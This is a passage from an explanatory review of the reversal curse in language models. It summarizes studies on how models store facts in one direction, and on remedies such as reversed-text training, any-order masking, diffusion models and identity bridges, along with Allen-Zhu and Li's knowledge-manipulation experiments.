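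FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Each row of K is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text so far. The function f turns negative responses into zero. Each row of V is a value, which makes certain next tokens more probable. The layer adds up the values, each weighted by its key's response.

To test this, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, such as "substitutes" at the end of the text, while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to subjects, such as television shows.

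The evidence that each value predicts what follows its key's pattern is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's top example in about 3.5 percent of cases. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so the link is real, but most individual memories don't hold a readable fact. A typical input activates hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the prediction of every individual memory, so facts appear to be spread across many memories.

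This kind of lookup table works in one direction. The layer compares its input with the keys and returns values, but it has no operation for finding a key from a value. To answer a reverse question, the model would need another entry, with a key that responds to the film and a value that promotes the director's name.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tested a simpler version of this picture by changing facts inside a trained model. It treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a linear memory that returns a stored value v when multiplied by the matching key k (Wk ≈ v). To insert a new fact, the method adds the product of one column of numbers and one row, which has the same form as the gradient step in the toy model. *SUIT* (2025), a later editing method, describes the usual assumption that the key encodes the entity and the value encodes the relation and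 the attribute. An edit to what follows "Daphne Barrington" therefore does not change the entry for her film. Berglund and colleagues note that edits made with the 2022 method did not carry over to the reverse direction, which they took as a sign that models store the two directions separately.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that gradient descent does build a kind of lookup table, because any linear layer trained this way can be rewritten as keys and values taken from its training data. In the toy model, the trained W equals its starting value plus a sum of terms, each an error times a past input. For a new input, these terms contribute the stored errors, each weighted by how much the new input overlaps with the past input it was stored with. The past inputs are the keys, and the errors are the values, which correct the output toward what came next. If B only ever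 came second, it supplied corrections but never a key, so the layer has no key for looking up A from B.

Even so, the way facts are stored cannot fully explain the reversal curse. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same linear memory to models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. Jeon and colleagues analyze why those models suffer less from the curse. If both kinds of model keep facts in the same kind of one-way table, the difference must come at least partly from which entries are added during training.

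### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, begin with a result that seems to contradict the theory of Zhu and colleagues. They trained standard transformers on invented facts involving six pairs of inverse relations, and represented each entity as a single item with its own vector rather than as a name made of several tokens. For one group of 2,500 to 100,000 entities, the training data included every fact in both directions. For a separate group, it included each fact in only one direction, and the models had to supply the other.

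The models largely succeeded, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.98. This measure averages a score for each question, which is 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Scores tended to rise with the number of entities, and a one-layer model did about as well as an 18-layer one. Wang and Sun reported the best score each model reached on the test facts during training, which makes the figures somewhat generous, but a model guessing blindly among thousands of entities could not reach 0.9 at any point in training.

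They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Standard transformers had an accuracy of 0.0 percent at every depth tested. The facts and relations followed the same scheme as before, so the difference had to come from the names.

Wang and Sun connect the reversal curse to the binding problem, a question in cognitive science about how a brain joins separate pieces of information into a single concept. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Olympics in one place and the center of the French Revolution in another thinks of the same Paris both times. Wang and Sun propose that a transformer does not reliably link such descriptions to a single concept.

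When a name appears in a model's input, the lower layers combine its tokens into a vector for that person. When the model is about to output a name, the upper layers form a vector for the person to be named. Next-token training doesn't require the input and output vectors for the same person to match. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" adjusts Tom's input vector and Mary's output vector, but the reverse question needs Mary's input vector and Tom's output vector. Wang and Sun call this mismatch "inconsistency", and it corresponds to the separate x and u in the toy model.

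They also propose a second obstacle, entanglement. A model cannot change its vector for a person directly. It can only change the weights that turn the name into the vector, and similar names share many of those weights. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that produce them in the layer below. If the loss L calls for changes to both, one training step moves a by

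Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that a needs. The second is the change meant for b, which also affects a in proportion to the overlap between the two patterns. If α and β have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, half of every correction to one person is also applied to the other. Wang and Sun argue that these errors build up from layer to layer.

### A model built to keep one representation

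To test the proposal, Wang and Sun built a model that had to use the same representation in both roles. They adapted Yann LeCun's 2022 joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation of what comes next instead of the raw input. A recognition module turns each name into a vector, and a semantic module predicts the object's vector from the vectors for the subject and the relation. Training moves the predicted vector toward the recognition module's vector for the right person and away from its vectors for other people in the same batch. Mary Stone therefore has the same vector whether she is in the question or the answer.

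With one layer in each module, this model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86 on reversals. As entanglement predicts, adding layers lowered the score, which fell to 0.23 with three recognition layers and eighteen semantic layers. Three runs of each configuration gave nearly the same results. Scores also dropped sharply when more people shared each part of a name, another pattern entanglement predicts, and some of the deeper models scored close to zero when twenty people shared each part.

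Increasing the model's width from 768 to 1,280 helped only a little. Replacing the recognition layers with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each name, helped much more, even though the larger standard module had almost as many effective parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million). This suggests that keeping people's representations separate matters more than capacity. But adding a memory layer to a standard transformer, without the shared representation, did not produce reversal at all.

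Wang and Sun also tested the design on a task that includes a reversal step. A model that has learned "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" should be able to work out that Z equals 8. It can add the values, but it must then attach the 8 to Z, which the training text mentioned last. Their design with a memory layer scored 0.72 on such questions, while models trained on ordinary next-token prediction failed.

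The design's makers acknowledge that they gave it a good deal of help. They specified where in the network each concept would appear, and the memory layer relies on every distinct name belonging to a distinct person, so it would have trouble with someone who goes by two names. The model also answers by ranking vectors rather than by writing text. The evidence for inconsistency is indirect, because it comes from the success of a model that enforces consistency, not from finding mismatched vectors inside an ordinary language model.

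Results from Ma and colleagues give the binding account some support. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on forward facts and statements linking each name to itself. The model reversed nearly all the facts when the names were one-token numbers, about half when they were ordinary two-token names, and a tenth when they were three tokens long. The binding account predicts this trend because a one-token name doesn't have to be assembled. But a longer name also gives the model more chances to make a mistake while writing it, so the trend alone doesn't show that binding is the cause.

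### Where the explanations differ

The accounts agree that a training step on "A is B" does not by itself help a model predict A from B, and that a transformer has enough capacity to store both directions. They disagree about what a model needs to learn reversal as a general rule. Wang and Sun's models with one vector per entity show that training on other facts in both orders can help a model reverse a fact it saw in only one, even with a standard transformer and a standard loss, so weight asymmetry is not a general law of next-token training.

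The 24-layer model of Zhu and colleagues also had one token per entity and still failed. The most likely reason is that it had too little training. Their largest dataset had 350 pairs in both orders, while Wang and Sun's smallest had 2,500 entities, each with facts for six pairs of relations. The 24-layer model trained for roughly 18,000 steps, and Wang and Sun's for 3 million. Settings such as the learning rate also differed, and neither study varied these one at a time. Running the 24-layer experiment with thousands of pairs and far more steps would show whether the model only needs more examples to learn the rule. If Wang and Sun are right, more examples should not be enough when names have several tokens. Their own models scored near zero with two-token names, which fits that prediction.

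Researchers could test the idea of separate one-way entries by editing a model that has learned to reverse invented facts. They would change one fact in the forward direction, then ask the reverse question. If the model keeps a separate entry for each direction, it should still give the old answer. If it stores the fact in the position of two shared vectors, moving one should change both answers.

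## Training changes that make the reverse direction work

Ordinary training on "A is B" gives a model no practice in predicting A from B, so most remedies for the reversal curse provide that practice. Some add to the training text, while others keep the text the same but change which words the model predicts and which words it predicts them from.

### Writing each fact in both orders

The simplest remedy is to add the reversed sentence, such as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", to the training set. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write such sentences, since models can easily reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. In one procedure, they gave the model a single training sentence, with examples of rephrasings and reversals to imitate. In another, they put the whole training set into the prompt and asked what followed from one particular document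 combined with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and generated text together.

Accuracy on reversals of the celebrity facts rose from near zero to almost perfect. The generated text also helped on a larger dataset about animals and objects with nonsense names. On that dataset, the fine-tuned model often did better than a model with the documents in its prompt. Questions about categories with only one fact in the training set remained hard.

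Another model has already reversed the facts in-context, so the fine-tuned model only has to store the result. This method suits teaching a model a few thousand documents. It would take a lot of compute for a pretraining corpus, which also would not fit in any prompt. Lampinen and colleagues already saw interference as prompts grew longer, and they kept only one document in eight when they tested in-context learning on their largest datasets.

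After plain fine-tuning, the model got some reversals right on the dataset of animals and objects, but Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it reached some of these answers by association, without reversing the fact. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may produce "eagles are a type of bird" partly because the sentence "eagles have wings" associates eagles with birds.

### Training on reversed text

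Golovneva and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token on every document twice, once as written and once backward. Reversed word by word, the sentence about Daphne Barrington begins "Time Through Journey A" and ends "Barrington Daphne". The model then has to predict the director from the film, but it learns her name in reverse order.

Entity-preserving reversal avoids this. A separate program finds the names in the text and keeps the words in each name in order, so the reversed sentence ends with "Daphne Barrington". Another method, which takes less compute, cuts the text into segments of random length, up to a maximum, and reverses only the order of the segments.

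Golovneva and colleagues compared these methods on pairs of made-up names. The training data gave every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test asked for the other half. Accuracy depended on the length of the names:

| Training method | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
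| Random segments, up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments, up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They found the same pattern with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of which began with the person's name. Given all six details, a model trained with entity-preserving reversal produced the full name 99 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for word reversal. When the model had to give only the surname, the scores were 0.3 percent with entity-preserving reversal and 99.3 percent with word reversal. Word reversal puts the surname directly after the details, while entity-preserving reversal keeps names in their normal order, so the model must write the first name before it can get to the surname.

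No method recovered a name from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it only from those details together.

Reversed text also worked for fine-tuning. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters learned name-first facts about invented celebrities and then had to name the person from the description. Its score rose from 0 to 90 percent with entity-preserving reversal and to 99 percent with random segments of up to 25 tokens. For description-first facts, where the reverse question asks for the description, standard training scored 4 percent, entity-preserving reversal 6 percent and random segments 70 percent. A random segment can be long enough to hold a long description, which the program that finds names does not keep together.

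The gains from reversed text in pretraining were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with a standard model trained with the same amount of computing on two trillion tokens of forward text. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, the model trained on reversed text named the celebrity child 10.4 percent of the time, against 3.9 percent for the standard model. Finding names in the text takes extra computing, so the researchers kept names intact in only 5 percent of the reversed text and reversed the rest word by word.

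On standard benchmarks, the same reverse-trained model averaged 47.6 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for the standard model trained on twice as much fresh text and 47.5 percent for a standard model trained on one trillion tokens of forward text. The model trained with random segments averaged 48.8 percent. Reversing text therefore produces slightly lower general ability than using the same computing on new text, but does not reduce it when no new text is left.

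### Predicting in any order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. Multiplying next-token predictions from left to right is only one way to calculate the probability of a text. One could just as well start with the last token or somewhere in the middle. For two tokens, the rules of probability require that

P(x₁ x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

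The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten tokens. A model has the "factorization curse" if it assigns a different probability to the same text when it predicts the tokens in an order other than the one used in training. Next-token training uses only one order, so a model can predict well in that order but fail in others.

The proposed remedy is to train on all of them at once. For each text, the training program picks a random share between 0 and 100 percent, hides that share of the tokens, and has the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Averaged over many texts, this minimizes

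L = −E_σ Σₜ log P(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1) … x_σ(t−1))

where σ is a random ordering of the tokens and E_σ is the average over all orderings.

Earlier models such as BERT also hid tokens, but they hid a fixed share, typically 15 percent. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the program hides each one independently. At a rate of 15 percent, it hides the whole name in about one text in 2,000. In the other texts, at least part of the name stays visible and can reveal any missing part. With a random rate, the program hides the whole name in one text in five.

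Kitouni and colleagues compared training methods on pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. Standard training scored 100 percent on forward questions and 0 percent on reverse questions, and adding text reversed token by token changed neither score. Training with a fixed masking rate scored 21 percent forward and 22 percent in reverse, while training with a random masking rate scored 100 percent in both directions.

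A model could pass such a test by assuming that every relation works both ways, which would be wrong for "Alice likes Bob". The researchers therefore added chains of three items, A → B → C, and asked what comes before and after B. A model trained on text with whole entities reversed but not marked got about half the answers right and gave the item from the wrong side 44 percent of the time. Marking the reversed entities with extra tokens corrected this. The model with the random rate made no such mistakes.

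Hiding text at a random rate also let a model recover 68 percent of names from birth dates in a set of 10,000 invented biographies. Golovneva and colleagues' models had scored near zero on the same kind of question, though with ten times as many people. Random hiding occasionally leaves little more than the birth date visible, which reversed text never does. Forward accuracy reached 100 percent early on, but reverse accuracy was still rising after many times as much training, possibly because such cases are rare.

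### Letting an existing model look ahead

Kitouni and colleagues used different network designs for different objectives. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* offers a cleaner comparison because it uses GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. The researchers fine-tuned GLM both ways on the name-first celebrity facts. On reverse questions, the models with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters both scored 0 percent after next-token training, but 88 and 74 percent, respectively, after blank-filling training.

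The same researchers then adapted blank filling to Llama, which normally lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. During fine-tuning, their method, BICO, removes this restriction, hides 15 percent of the tokens, and computes the loss only on the hidden tokens. Because Llama was not trained to use later tokens, BICO treats a token three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. Half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction, because without them the model did not stop generating text when it should. After fine-tuning, the model generates text from left to right as before.

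Reverse accuracy rose from 0 to 68 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and to 72 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version. Forward accuracy also rose slightly. The fixed 15 percent rate did less harm here than in the tests by Kitouni and colleagues, perhaps because Llama could already produce fluent text and was still being trained on next-token prediction.

On description-first facts, BICO made the right description more probable but hardly changed the exact-match score. Its gains on practical tasks were also small. Accuracy on math problems that required working backward from the answer rose from 5.3 to 6.5 percent. In a translation test with 100 phrases, the model scored 51 percent from English to Chinese before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Chinese-to-English examples, it scored 63 percent with next-token prediction and 69 percent with BICO.

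### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models use any-order prediction throughout training. They generate text by starting with all of it hidden and filling it in over several steps. Researchers studying the reversal curse in these models have looked most closely at LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

Jeon and colleagues point out that random hiding does not by itself explain why these models reverse facts. Hiding the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" trains the model to predict her name before the film's title. A reverse question puts the title first and the name after it, an order that this training did not include.

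Their explanation starts from a model with one attention layer. If B is visible and the model has to fill a hidden position, B adds this amount to the score of A:

α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, and α is the share of attention that the hidden position gives to B. In most current models, the distance between two tokens affects α but not Y. Training on "[hidden] is B" with the answer A raises Y(A, B), and the question "B is [hidden]" uses the same Y(A, B). The training therefore also helps the model answer the reverse question, as long as the hidden position still gives B enough attention when B comes first. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, under an assumption about the model's vectors that they describe as an idealization.

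In their experiments, one-layer diffusion models that had seen pairs of letters in one order scored between 34 and 56 percent on the reverse order, depending on the length of the text, while a one-layer autoregressive model scored zero. The way a model represents position also mattered, as the theory predicts. On ten-token texts, reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent when the model mixed position into each token's content, 43 percent with the rotary encoding that most current models use, and 99.8 percent with a method that only adjusts attention by distance. Relative position encodings don't help without the change of training objective, since Zhu and colleagues found the reversal curse in next-token models that used them.

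The letter pairs involved no relations, so a model that always swapped them would have been right. Jeon and colleagues say their theory does not cover how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or when it will wrongly reverse a fact. They also fine-tuned LLaDA on real parent–child facts in one direction. The probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose steadily but stayed below that for forward questions.

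Diffusion models can still fail at reversal. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found this when they edited facts in LLaDA and Dream for *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. Their tracing experiments indicate that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible, and that the early feed-forward layers use the result to look up the fact. The lookup key therefore depends on the question's phrasing and direction.

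Editing methods carried over from autoregressive models changed the answer to the edited sentence but not the answers to reverse questions. Guo and colleagues then wrote a second entry for the reverse direction, computed by hiding the subject instead of the object. They also averaged each entry over several partly hidden versions of the sentence. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22 to 63 percent in LLaDA and from 20 to 84 percent in Dream.

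The first edits left the reverse answers unchanged, which suggests that the models store the two directions separately, at least for these facts. But the pretraining data for LLaDA and Dream may have included many of these facts in both orders, so the experiment can't show how a diffusion model stores a fact that appeared in only one order.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues kept next-token prediction and added no reversed facts. They added statements that are true of anyone, which they call an identity bridge. They randomly paired real first names into 100 invented couples and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three kinds of question and answer:

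| Question | Answer | Copies per couple |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

In the training text, "Q:" comes before each question and "A:" before each answer. The test question is "The wife of Bob is?", and the right answer is Alice. Training on the husbands alone left reverse accuracy at zero, while the full recipe raised it to about 50 percent. Results were similar on a parallel dataset of parents and children.

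The theory relies on the tendency of gradient descent to keep the weight matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) small. In a simplified case with one couple, Alice and Bob, and no relation words, the matrix holds the scores for predicting each name from each name. The score is 1 for Bob after Alice and x for Alice after Bob. If the other two entries are zero, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. Training on statements that map each name to itself sets the other two entries to 1. The norm is then 2.24 if x = 0 but only 2 if x = 1, so learning the reverse fact lowers the norm.

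In the pretrained model, however, the plain form of the bridge failed. Training on "The name of Alice is? Alice" and "The name of Bob is? Bob" together with the forward facts left reverse accuracy at zero. The method needs the roundabout question about the wife of Alice's husband. The researchers prove that, in their one-layer model, this version is equivalent to a task in which "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the model must apply to Bob what it has learned about Alice's husband. The added statement is a tautology, but it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice". If the model represents "Alice's husband" much as it represents Bob, this is close to training on the reverse question itself.

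The same statement also teaches the model to copy the name in the question, which would lead it to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learned this shortcut within a few training steps, largely dropped it, and then slowly drifted back toward it. Repeating the forward fact six times helped to limit the copying. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the model's weights. It was 55 percent at a weight decay of 0.30, but 12 percent at 0.15 and 33 percent at 0.45. Accuracy also falls as names get longer, so the method is far from a general solution. Each fact also needs its own bridge, so a developer would have to find the names and the inverse relation in every sentence.

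### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when a remedy for the reversal curse works. They tested a BERT-style model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and a left-to-right model that reads each passage twice, first with some words hidden and then complete. Only the complete copy counts toward the loss, so the left-to-right model still learns by next-token prediction. On reversals of the celebrity facts, BERT-Large scored 86 percent and the left-to-right Gemma-3 scored 45 percent, although Gemma-3 is more than ten times the size.

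The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the source, the entity that comes first in the forward fact (Daphne Barrington, for example). They still hid the relation and the film. Reverse accuracy fell to 0 percent for every dataset on which they could run this test. So even a model that sees text on both sides must at some point predict the source without seeing it. The BERT-style model learned the reverse direction reliably only when training hid both the source and the target at various times.

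Coda-Forno and colleagues next compared the activity in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered a forward question and just before it answered the matching reverse question. If both answers drew on one shared record of the fact, the two patterns should be closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. A linear classifier also could not reliably distinguish the shift in activity between a fact and its reverse from the shift between that fact and some other fact, so the models did not seem to apply a standard "reverse this" operation. They conclude that the models probably store each direction separately.

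The evidence for this is suggestive. The distances are averages over only twenty facts, and some distance is expected because the model is about to produce a different word in each case. The researchers also note that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the directions.

This conclusion is compatible with the shared storage described by Jeon and colleagues. Their model uses the number Y(A, B) whenever it predicts A from B, whichever comes first in the text, and a different number, Y(B, A), to predict B from A. Hiding tokens at random trains both numbers.

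### Size, data or objective

Model size is the least likely cause of the failure. GLM's score rose from 0 percent to at least 74 percent at both sizes when only the objective changed. Llama-2 models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters both scored 0 percent on the reversed name-first facts after standard training and above 90 percent after fine-tuning with random segments.

Data and objective are harder to separate, because together they determine what the model has to predict. With next-token prediction, a model can learn to give the director's name from the film if the text also puts the film before the name. It can also learn this from the original text if the objective sometimes hides the name and makes the model predict it. The failure therefore comes from combining next-token prediction with text that states a fact in only one order. A larger model trained in the same way on the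 same text gets no more training in predicting the name from the film.

Most of these remedies supply that practice separately for each fact, so they do not teach a model to reverse new facts it learns from ordinary text. The clearest exceptions are Wang and Sun's models, which learned reversal from other facts but needed a single vector for each entity. For facts about the ordinary names in a pretraining corpus, developers still have to choose reversed text or an any-order objective before training the model on those facts.

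## Classifying, comparing and searching stored facts

Knowledge manipulation means answering a question that requires an operation on a stored fact, such as classifying, comparing or inverting it. For example, a model that can recall that a woman was born in October should also be able to tell that she was born in an even-numbered month. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied four such operations in models that they trained from scratch on facts about invented people. One of the four, finding a person from her attributes, is the task that models fail in the reversal curse.

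### A hundred thousand invented people

The researchers generated biographies of 100,000 people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger "was born on October 2, 1996", grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Each attribute has its own sentence, built from one of about fifty templates.

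Most of the tests used a version with five biographies per person, which differ in wording and sentence order but always start with the person's name. In a companion study by the same researchers, this variety raised accuracy on simple questions about people's attributes to 96.6 percent, from 9.7 percent for models that had read one biography per person.

The main model uses a 12-layer GPT-2 architecture. It first learned the biographies of all 100,000 people. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of these people and tested it on the other half. The model had therefore been trained on the biography of everyone in the test, and on answers to the same kind of question about thousands of other people. It could also recall birth dates almost perfectly and majors 98 percent of the time, so poor storage would not explain a failure to manipulate these facts.

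### Retrieving part of a fact

Retrieval is the simplest of the four operations, but it can fail when a question asks for only part of what the model learned. The slides for *Physics of Language Models* give rounded scores for one such case. The model gave the full birth date 100 percent of the time, but when asked only for the year, it was right 20 percent of the time. (There were 200 possible years, so guessing would score 0.5 percent.)

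Every date in the biographies is in the American order, so the model learned to predict "1996" after "October 2". When asked for the year alone, the model has to produce it directly from the name, without that context. If it writes the month and day first, it can predict the year as it did in training.

The order of two attributes can matter for the same reason. When every biography gave the employer before the employer's city, the model scored 98 percent on "Which company and where did Anya work for?" but only 5 percent on "Where and which company?", according to the slides. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies made both orders easy. Both questions give the name and ask for attributes, so the dependence on order isn't limited to reversing names and descriptions.

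### Is October an even month?

In the classification task, the model had to say whether a person was born in an even month, and random guessing would score 50 percent. After fine-tuning on questions about 2,500 people, the model answered correctly for 60.4 percent of new people. The score rose to 75.9 percent with 10,000 people, 86.4 percent with 25,000 and 95.3 percent with 50,000.

The detailed results support the claim that the model learns this task very inefficiently without a chain of thought. The rule has only twelve cases, and 25,000 people provide about 2,000 examples of each. The paper's summary goes further than these results. Allen-Zhu and Li write that models fail at the task without a chain of thought even after 25,000 examples, and the slides put the score at 50 percent.

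When the researchers instead asked for the birth month as a number, which is 10 for Anya, fine-tuning on 10,000 people gave 91.6 percent accuracy. A model that could compute this number internally and then determine whether it was even would score about 96 percent on the original question, because about half of its wrong numbers would still give the right answer. The actual score was 75.9 percent, so most of the loss comes from the extra step of determining whether the number is even.

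The gap is much larger for majors. The researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model gave the correct score for a new person's major 91.7 percent of the time. But when asked for the remainder after dividing that score by 5, it was right only 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

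The researchers also fine-tuned models on answers that sometimes stated the relevant fact first, such as "October" before "Yes". The table compares direct answers with answers that state the fact first, after fine-tuning on data about 50,000 people. The baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Question | Baseline | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month as a number | 8.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
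| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Score of the major | 1.0% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Score of the major, remainder after dividing by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference between the two scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

When the model writes out the fact before answering, nearly all its remaining errors come from recalling the fact wrongly. In the even-month task with 10,000 people, for example, the model wrote the right month 91.0 percent of the time. If it had always judged those months correctly and guessed when the month was wrong, it would have scored 95.5 percent. Its actual score was 94.2 percent.

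Practice with written-out facts did little to improve direct answers. With 10,000 people, it raised the direct score for judging whether a birth month is even from 75.9 to 80.3 percent, and with 50,000 it raised the score for comparing majors only from 53.9 to 55.0 percent. Fine-tuning the GPT-2 model to recall everyone's attributes before teaching it the new task also made little difference. But with a Llama model of the same size, it raised the direct score for comparing birth months from 64.3 to 82.9 percent, so such preparation may sometimes help.

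### Comparing a hundred options

The model had largely learned to compare the twelve months, which form 144 ordered pairs, after fine-tuning on 50,000 people, but a hundred majors form 10,000 pairs. To test whether a larger model and more data would be enough, the researchers trained a model with the Mistral architecture, about 5.5 times the size of the first, on biographies of 5 million people, with many more wordings of each biography.

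Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model to compare the majors of pairs drawn from up to 2.5 million of these people. With 2.5 million, it was right 69.7 percent of the time, or 73.0 percent if it had first practiced recalling the facts, against a baseline of 50.5 percent. They describe this result as barely better than random, but it is at least 19 points above the baseline, and accuracy was still rising with the number of people. It had been 56.1 percent with 500,000 people and 63.8 percent with a million.

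When the model directly gave the exact difference between two majors' scores, its accuracy stayed close to chance, at 1.2 or 3.8 percent against a baseline of 1 percent. When it wrote down both majors first, it got 79 to 83 percent right. With the same number of invented people, direct answers about the difference between days of the month, which had 28 possible values, were right about 50 percent of the time. The number of possible values therefore seems to matter a good deal. A larger model and fifty times as many people did not remove the need for written steps, but the rising scores give no reason to think that direct comparison is impossible.

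### Searching for a person

In inverse search, the model must name a person from their attributes. The researchers tried ten versions of the question. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name, and the model still scored close to zero for people in the test half. Mixing the questions into the original training did not help. Larger models and datasets did not help either, whereas the results for classification and comparison improved slowly with more data.

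In one set of biographies, every sentence began with the full name, so Anya's name often came right after one of her attributes. Inverse search failed there too, probably because her name had already appeared at the start of the biography and the model could copy it instead of recalling it from the attributes. This fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that training must sometimes hide the source of a fact.

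Accuracy improved when the researchers moved the name's first appearance to the second sentence, the third or the end, which meant the model had to predict the name from the attributes before it. Fine-tuning on reverse questions about the other half of the population did not produce the same improvement. Those questions can teach the model what kind of answer to give, but they do not store an association from October 2, 1996 to Anya.

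Allen-Zhu and Li call this a fundamental limitation of left-to-right models and say that bidirectional models such as BERT would not overcome it. They argue that BERT struggles even with forward questions because it learns to fill in "Platforms" from "Meta" rather than from the person's name. This objection applies to BERT's original training but not to bidirectional prediction in general, since Kitouni and colleagues largely solved a similar problem by varying the share of words hidden during training.

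### Why written steps help with some questions only

"What month was Anya born in?" is a forward question, and once a model has written down the answer, October, it can easily apply a rule to it. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell, without writing out the sum, whether two small numbers in the prompt added up to an even number. A comparison works the same way, except that the model answers two forward questions before the final step.

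In an inverse search, the useful thing to write down would be Anya's name, which is the answer. Listing candidates and checking each one is impractical with 100,000 people unless something narrows the list.

Some texts contain an index that makes the search possible. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses online, so the model had learned to recall each from the other. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for this reason. The remedy still depends on training text that supplies both directions, but only a short number has to appear on both sides, not a whole passage.

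### GPT-4 and its successors

The researchers also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies, chosen because GPT-3.5 could give their birth dates. GPT-4 gave 99 percent of the dates correctly. The researchers then asked it whether each person was born in an even month and told it to answer only yes or no, so it could not write out any steps first. It was right 50.7 percent of the time. These figures and the ones that follow are from Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), *Physics of Language Models*, a shorter version for the ICLR conference.

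GPT-4 was better at identifying which of two people was born first, with 81.6 percent accuracy over all pairs. Accuracy fell to 71.1 percent for people born between 1900 and 1950, and to 52.3 percent for those born between 1900 and 1910, slightly below the guessing baseline of 54.5 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the decline reflects the number of examples in the training data. GPT-4 may also have stored only rough dates for each person, which would be enough to place someone from 1850 before someone from 1950, but not to order two people born three years apart.

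Inverse search gave the most lopsided results:

| Task for GPT-4 | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Next or previous sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Birth date from name, or name from birth date | 99% | 42% |
| Other half of a famous Chinese couplet | 66.5% | 7.3% |
| Last or first character of a Chinese idiom | 90.6% | 17.6% |

The birth-date questions also gave the person's occupation and birthplace, and a partly correct answer earned half a point, so GPT-4's score of 42 percent does not mean that it found the full name 42 percent of the time. Each idiom has four characters, and the prompt showed three of them. Accuracy rose from 17.6 percent when the first character was missing to 36.1 percent for the second, 76.7 percent for the third and 90.6 percent for the fourth. The researchers estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get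 more than 80 percent of the first characters right, but they did not test people.

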